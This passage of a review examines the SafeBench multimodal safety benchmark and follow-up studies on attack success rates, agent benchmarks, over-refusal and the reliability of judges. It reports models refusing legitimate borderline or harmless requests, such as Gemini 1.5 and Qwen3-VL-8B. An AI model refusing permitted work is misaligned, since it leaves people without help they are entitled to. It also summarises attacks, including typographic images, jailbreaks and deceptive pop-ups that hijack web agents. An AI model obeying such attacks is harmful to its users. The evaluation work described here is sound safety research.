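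### DeepSeek's models

A few months later, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had attracted wide attention, the group reused some of SafeBench's questions. In *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested two text-only models, an image generator and DeepSeek-VL2, a multimodal model. They tested DeepSeek-VL2 on a sample from SafeBench and MM-SafetyBench covering 13 kinds of risk that the two sets share. The paper gives the sample size as 1,300 queries in one place and 1,500 text-image pairs in another, with 750 pairs for each of two kinds of image.

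Some of the images illustrated the request, as in SafeBench, and the rest were typographic, meaning they contained written words. The typographic images produced an attack success rate 20.3 points higher on average, reaching 40% for economic harm and 38% for fraud. With illustrative pictures, even categories with relatively high rates, such as health and legal advice, reached only 4% to 6%. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek-VL2's training included too few typographic attacks.

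The researchers concluded that DeepSeek-VL2's low ASR against illustrative pictures came from its poor understanding of images, not from safety training. When they read its answers, they found that many were gibberish, such as a single word or symbol repeated over and over. The automatic judges had counted these as safe because they contained nothing harmful.

Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are gibberish and 4 of the other 40 are unsafe. The ASR is 4%, but 10% of the intelligible answers are unsafe. If a later version fixes the gibberish and refuses no more often than before, its ASR will rise to about 10% and it will seem less safe. The study doesn't report how many answers were gibberish, so nobody can correct DeepSeek-VL2's ASR for this. The researchers mention the problem in connection with illustrative pictures, so part of the 20.3-point difference may come from gibberish rather than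 from any special effect of written words.

The same problem could affect any ASR, including those from 2024. A simple remedy is to report refusals, unsafe answers and failures to answer separately. The DeepSeek study also used different judges from SafeBench's. Its judges were GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with human checks on a sample, so its rates shouldn't be ranked with those from 2024.

For the text-only models, the researchers wrote 3,100 new test cases in Chinese and English, based on a Chinese standard for generative AI services. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, had an average ASR 31 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. The researchers attribute the gap to the visible reasoning, although the two models' training also differed. They also report that the ASR was 21.7 points higher in English than in Chinese, but nearly all of that difference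 comes from R1, which averaged about 62% in English and 22% in Chinese, while V3 averaged 13% and 9%. When the researchers added jailbreaks, V3 became the less safe model, with ASRs of 95% to 100% for many kinds of risk.

### From answers to actions

The group has since moved on to agents, models that act as well as answer. *AGENTSAFE*, presented at the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, tests models that control simulated robots. It has 1,350 hazardous tasks, organised around Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and separately examines whether a model perceives its surroundings correctly, what it plans and what it does. The survey *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that even models that perceived well often failed to plan safely after recognising a hazard, and that one of them, Step-v1-8k, refused almost nothing.

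*SecureWebArena* (Ying, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested nine web-browsing models on 330 tasks across six simulated websites, for a total of 2,970 runs. Some attacks came from the user's instructions and others from the web page. Deceptive pop-ups were the most effective, achieving the attacker's aim in 77% to 100% of runs depending on the model. The researchers determined these outcomes from the websites' own records, which avoids the doubts about using language models as judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average failure rate of the five general-purpose models, 65%, although the paper describes its resistance as comparatively strong. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest of the five, 46%. Two models trained specially to operate screens, UI-TARS-1.5 and Aguvis, did better still, at about 31% and 28%. Jailbreaks against Aguvis succeeded at the reasoning stage in every run but at the end in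 only 35%. The researchers observed agents stopping when they reached a dangerous step, but an agent unable to finish the task would produce the same figures, and the benchmark has no matching harmless tasks to tell the two apart.

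## How outside researchers have used and judged the approach

Other researchers have used SafeBench's questions, but there is little sign that they have used its jury. Many papers that mention "SafeBench" mean the 500 FigStep questions, and only the reference list shows which set a paper used. A check of papers that cite the Beihang framework found one outside team that ran its questions and two that criticise it by name. Others, such as *SafeLawBench* (2025), list it among their references, which doesn't show whether its results hold up. No paper in that check repeated the 2024 ranking of models or the comparison of the jury with human labels. The only evidence found for the kappa of 0.89 is therefore the Beihang group's own experiment, though the check didn't cover every citing paper and a rerun may exist.

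### Who has run the questions

In *Automated Safety Benchmarking*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) present a system that builds or updates safety benchmarks without human work. SafeBench was one of the older benchmarks they wanted to improve on. They tested a range of vision-language models on SafeBench's questions and used three safety classifiers to judge the answers. The average attack success rate was 22.8%, with a gap of 54.3 percentage points between the safest and least safe models.

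The 2024 results look similar, with an average of about 21% and a range of 54.4 points. This is mildly reassuring because the judges and most of the models were different, but it could be a coincidence. Zhu and colleagues' comparison gives only summary figures for SafeBench, so it doesn't show whether the models in both tests ranked in the same order. On average, a model's ASR was only 8.3 points from the mean, so most models had similar scores and a few outliers account for much of the range.

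They then replaced SafeBench's weakest questions. Half of a question's score depended on how evenly it divided a sample of models:

separability = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of models that give a harmful answer. A question that every model refuses scores 0, one that a tenth of the models answer harmfully scores 0.47, and one that splits them evenly scores 1. The rest of the score depended on how harmful the judges found the answers and how much the question differed from others in the set. Replacing the worst fifth of the questions raised the average ASR to 26.9%, and replacing the worst half raised it to 31.8%. This suggests that many SafeBench questions do little to distinguish between models. But the researchers chose the new questions partly because they drew harmful answers, so some increase was almost certain. SafeBench's own comparison with older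 sets has the same weakness.

The Beihang group itself also reused SafeBench questions in ATLAS 2025, a contest it co-organised. The 86 teams tried to make multimodal models give harmful answers. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers took 180 written requests from SafeBench for the first phase, and the teams supplied their own images and wording. The targets were two open models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B. The best teams succeeded with more than nine in ten requests.

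A single language model judged the entries instead of the jury. Cost may have been a reason. If every team had submitted a full set, the jury would have needed about 340,000 model calls to judge 30,960 answers. Still, the contest would have been a good chance to compare the jury with human labels on jailbreak attempts, where the jury's accuracy is least certain.

### Criticism by name

In the 2025 preprint of *USB*, Zheng and colleagues complained that some of SafeBench's pairs were irrelevant or harmless and that the set was too easy. The introduction to the final version, presented at the ACL computational linguistics conference in 2026, keeps only the second complaint. The 2024 results give it some support. Commercial models had an average attack success rate of 2%, or 46 unsafe answers out of 2,300, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

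Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) compare SafeBench with seven other benchmarks and their own, *CSR-Bench*. They mark SafeBench as lacking text-only versions of its questions, tests of excessive refusal, bias or hallucination, and questions that require a model to combine image and text. Most of this is accurate. SafeBench does have 100 requests under the heading of bias, but *CSR-Bench* tests more specifically whether a model will judge people's character or likely behaviour from their appearance.

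### A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score

SafeBench contains no harmless control questions or any other check for over-refusal, so a model that refuses every request has an ASR of 0%. Phi-3-Vision may have scored 1.2% in 2024 because it recognised danger or because it refused anything that sounded sensitive, and the results can't show which.

*VLSU*, a study from Apple by Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026), shows how misleading such scores can be. The researchers collected 8,187 pairs of real photographs and written queries, and had three people label each pair. About a third of the pairs are unsafe, a quarter are safe and the rest are borderline, meaning they touch on a harmful subject without harmful intent. An example is a picture from a chemistry textbook with a question about what the mixtures could make. The researchers then asked 17 models to classify these pairs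 and those in older benchmarks.

On MM-SafetyBench, where every pair counts as unsafe, the small open model GLM-4.1V classified 95.7% of pairs correctly and GPT-5 54.4%. On Apple's set, with borderline pairs counted as safe, GLM-4.1V fell to 40.8% and GPT-5 rose to 81.6%. A program that called everything unsafe would score 100% on MM-SafetyBench and 33% on Apple's set, so GLM-4.1V's high MM-SafetyBench score came largely from calling nearly everything unsafe. The experiment measured classification rather than refusal, but a SafeBench score also doesn't show whether a model is overcautious with safe inputs.

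Palaskar and colleagues also measured refusals in two models. Under one set of instructions, Gemini 1.5 refused 90.8% of unsafe queries and 62.4% of borderline ones. Under more permissive instructions, it refused 53.9% and 10.4%. On SafeBench, the model would simply look safer under the first set, even though it refused most of the borderline queries, which were legitimate.

*CSR-Bench* includes 296 harmless pairs that contain alarming words or images, such as a violent idiom or a scene from a game. The table gives its results for seven of the 16 models tested.

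| Model | Access | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | open | 70.3% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | commercial | 66.6% | 93.4% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | commercial | 62.2% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | open | 58.9% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | commercial | 54.9% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | open | 50.6% | 74.5% |
| Ovis2.5-9B | open | 36.2% | 90.0% |

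Qwen3-VL-8B was the safest model by SafeBench's measure, but it did not answer more than a third of the harmless requests normally. Ovis2.5-9B was among the most helpful and the least safe. Liu, Shi and colleagues see a clear trade-off between safety and helpfulness, but Gemini 3 Pro came first on harmless requests and second on harmful ones, so a model can do fairly well at both.

The rate of over-refusal depends heavily on the questions. In *Lingua-SafetyBench*, Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026) adapted two existing sets of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests and found that the Qwen3-VL models wrongly refused only about 1.5% of them. Llama 3.2 had the highest refusal rate, at 6% to 7%, and also the lowest attack success rate. These refusal rates differ so much from those in *CSR-Bench* that a developer shouldn't rely on a single set of harmless questions either.

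### Harmful text that gives the danger away

SafeBench can be criticized for visual leakage, although its blank-image experiment showed that the pictures still affect how often models refuse. Newer results cast some doubt on the critics' assumption that harmful text makes a question easy to refuse. *Lingua-SafetyBench* has 51,000 image-text pairs in which the text carries the danger and 49,440 in which the image does. Across 11 open models, the average ASR was 47.2% for the text-led pairs and 32.3% for the image-led ones. But the two halves contain different requests, and some models may have given harmless answers only because they misread the image. The ASR was 21.2% for pictures without writing and 40.1% for pictures combined with written keywords.

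Better safety training may also change whether text-led or image-led pairs succeed more often. For Qwen3-VL, the newest family in the main test, the ASR in English and Chinese was 23.8% for text-led pairs and 26.4% for image-led ones. Zhu and colleagues found further support for the critics. When they removed the part of their system that makes the danger depend on how image and text relate, the resulting benchmark's average ASR fell from 39.2% to 33.3%. Explicit requests like SafeBench's were therefore a reasonable test of the weaker open models of 2024, but they probably reveal less about models with stronger safety training.

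### Harmless parts that are dangerous together

SafeBench has no category for harmless text and a harmless image that are harmful together. *USB* covers all four combinations of safe and risky text with safe and risky images. Apple uses finer labels, with separate ratings for the image, the text and the two together, and 17 of the 27 possible combinations of ratings occur in practice.

Models classified about 90% of image-text pairs correctly when the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe. When only the combination was unsafe, as with a rooftop photograph and a remark that hints at self-harm, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%. In 34% of the errors on pairs that required joint understanding, the model had classified the image and the text correctly on their own but misjudged the combination. SafeBench doesn't test for this kind of error, and adding new questions wouldn't be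 enough to close the gap, because its jurors don't receive the image.

For three of its four parts, *CSR-Bench* includes a text-only control, in which Gemini rewrote each image and question as a single sentence with the same meaning. Of 13 models, 12 handled the harmful requests less safely when part of the information was in an image, and the median drop was 8.3 points. This is better evidence that images weaken safety than SafeBench's comparison of multimodal models with their backbones, because it tests the same model both ways. However, Gemini's rewriting may also have made the danger more obvious.

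### One language and one turn

SafeBench consists of single requests in one language, while *Lingua-SafetyBench* has 100,440 pairs in ten. Language had a modest overall effect on the average attack success rate, which ranged from 37.5% in English to 44.0% in Finnish. An English-only test therefore makes models look slightly safer than they are.

The average ASR of Alibaba's Qwen models fell from 53.8% for Qwen2-VL to 46.5% for Qwen2.5-VL and 31.3% for Qwen3-VL. This suggests that the decline in safety from Qwen-VL-Chat to Qwen2-VL in 2024 was not the start of a trend. But English and Chinese benefited most. For text-led requests, the gap between those two languages and the other eight widened from 2.5 points to 7.0 and then 11.9, so a developer who tested only in English would miss much of the remaining risk.

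SafeBench tests single requests, so it also misses users who approach a harmful subject gradually. *SafeDialBench* (2025) tests this gradual approach with Chinese and English conversations of 3 to 10 turns, but it covers text-only models, so it doesn't show how multimodal models would do. SafeBench is broader than *VLSU*, *CSR-Bench* and *Lingua-SafetyBench* in that it includes spoken requests.

### Labels and judges that disagree

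A benchmark that adds harmless questions must label them as harmless, and those labels can create new problems. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) audited six benchmarks, not including SafeBench, that label situations as safe or unsafe. In a typical example, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains, and the picture shows either a rail yard from above or the view from the track.

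On the chat portion of MSSBench, one of the six, a rule that called an image unsafe if its longest side exceeded 640 pixels was right 82.3% of the time, matching or beating six of seven commercial models. The benchmark's makers had taken the safe pictures from a standard photo collection and the unsafe ones from the web, where images tended to be larger. SafeBench can't have this fault at present, because every pair is harmful and one image generator made all the pictures. If harmless controls are added, their images would need to be made the same way to avoid it.

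The audit also shows that the choice of a single judge could move the result by 20 percentage points. Three models judged whether the same answers from Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, warned of any risk. For the unsafe scenes, GPT-6.1 Sol found a warning in 65% of the answers, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 53% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 45%. Yet the question was clear enough to people: two who labelled 100 answers from this experiment agreed with each other on 98.9% of them, and with the judges' majority on 94% and 96%.

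That supports SafeBench's use of several judges, although the audit's judges were much stronger than SafeBench's jurors and didn't discuss the answers. A single judge can also do well if researchers check it. In *Lingua-SafetyBench*, GPT-5 agreed with human labels on 93.4% of 3,840 answers, and Shi and colleagues report the agreement for each language.

People also disagree about which requests should be answered. On Apple's set, individual annotators matched the majority label with an F1 score of 91%, where F1 combines the share of unsafe pairs that an annotator catches with the share of the annotator's unsafe labels that are correct. Apple's set has a borderline class for such cases. SafeBench has no such class and treats all 2,300 requests as harmful.

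### Does the gap between commercial and open models remain?

Newer tests produce different results depending on what they measure. The table shows some of the strongest models of each kind, with weaker commercial ones for contrast.

| Test and measure | Commercial models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues: ASR, lower is safer | Claude Sonnet 4, 2.2%; GPT-4.1, 7.1%; Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21.4%; Grok 4, 34.1% | Phi-3.5-Vision, 19.1%; Gemma 3 27B, 19.5%; Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 22.4% |
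| *CSR-Bench*: harmful requests handled safely | Gemini 3 Pro, 66.6%; Doubao Seed 1.6, 62.2% | Qwen3-VL-8B, 70.3%; Qwen3-VL-4B, 61.2% |
| *VLSU*: F1 for spotting unsafe pairs | GPT-5, 74.6%; Claude Sonnet 4.5, 68.3%; GPT-4o, 54.1% | Gemma 3 12B, 65.7%; Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 65.0% |
| Barrios and Barrios: accuracy on MSSBench chat | Claude Opus 5.5, 88.4%; Claude Sonnet 5.5, 78.8%; GPT-6.1 Sol, 74.2%; GPT-6 Luna, 65.8% | Molmo2-O-7B, 74.9%; LFM2.5-VL-3B, 72.8%; Qwen3.5-9B, 69.8% |

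Zhu and colleagues' results, on the benchmark their system built, come closest to the 2024 pattern. Across the models in their main table, ASR averages 14% for the five commercial models and 42% for the 15 open ones. This 28-point gap is close to SafeBench's 26.4. As in 2024, the two groups overlapped considerably. Phi-3.5-Vision and Gemma 3 27B were slightly safer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and five open models were safer than Grok 4.

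The gap between commercial and open models shrinks or disappears when a model must infer the danger from text and image together. An open model ranked first for safety in *CSR-Bench*, though it also refused harmless requests too often. In Apple's test, the best commercial models led by about 9 points, but GPT-4o did worse than seven of the nine open models. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded only 6.2% of the time in the test by Zhu and colleagues, so a model can reliably refuse harmful requests and still be poor at telling unsafe image-text pairs from borderline ones.

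The audit covers the newest models. Claude Opus 5.5 led by a wide margin on the full set of questions, and it also led, with 92.0%, on a smaller set from which the researchers had removed the image-size clue. But Molmo2-O-7B, a small open model, did about as well as GPT-6.1 Sol on the full set and better than GPT-6 Luna. The open models in the audit have at most 9.7 billion parameters, so the comparison may understate what larger open models can do. The audit also measures whether a model can label a scene correctly, which doesn't guarantee a safe answer. When questions included no safety instruction, LFM2.5-VL-3B gave a warning for about a quarter of both the unsafe and the safe scenes.
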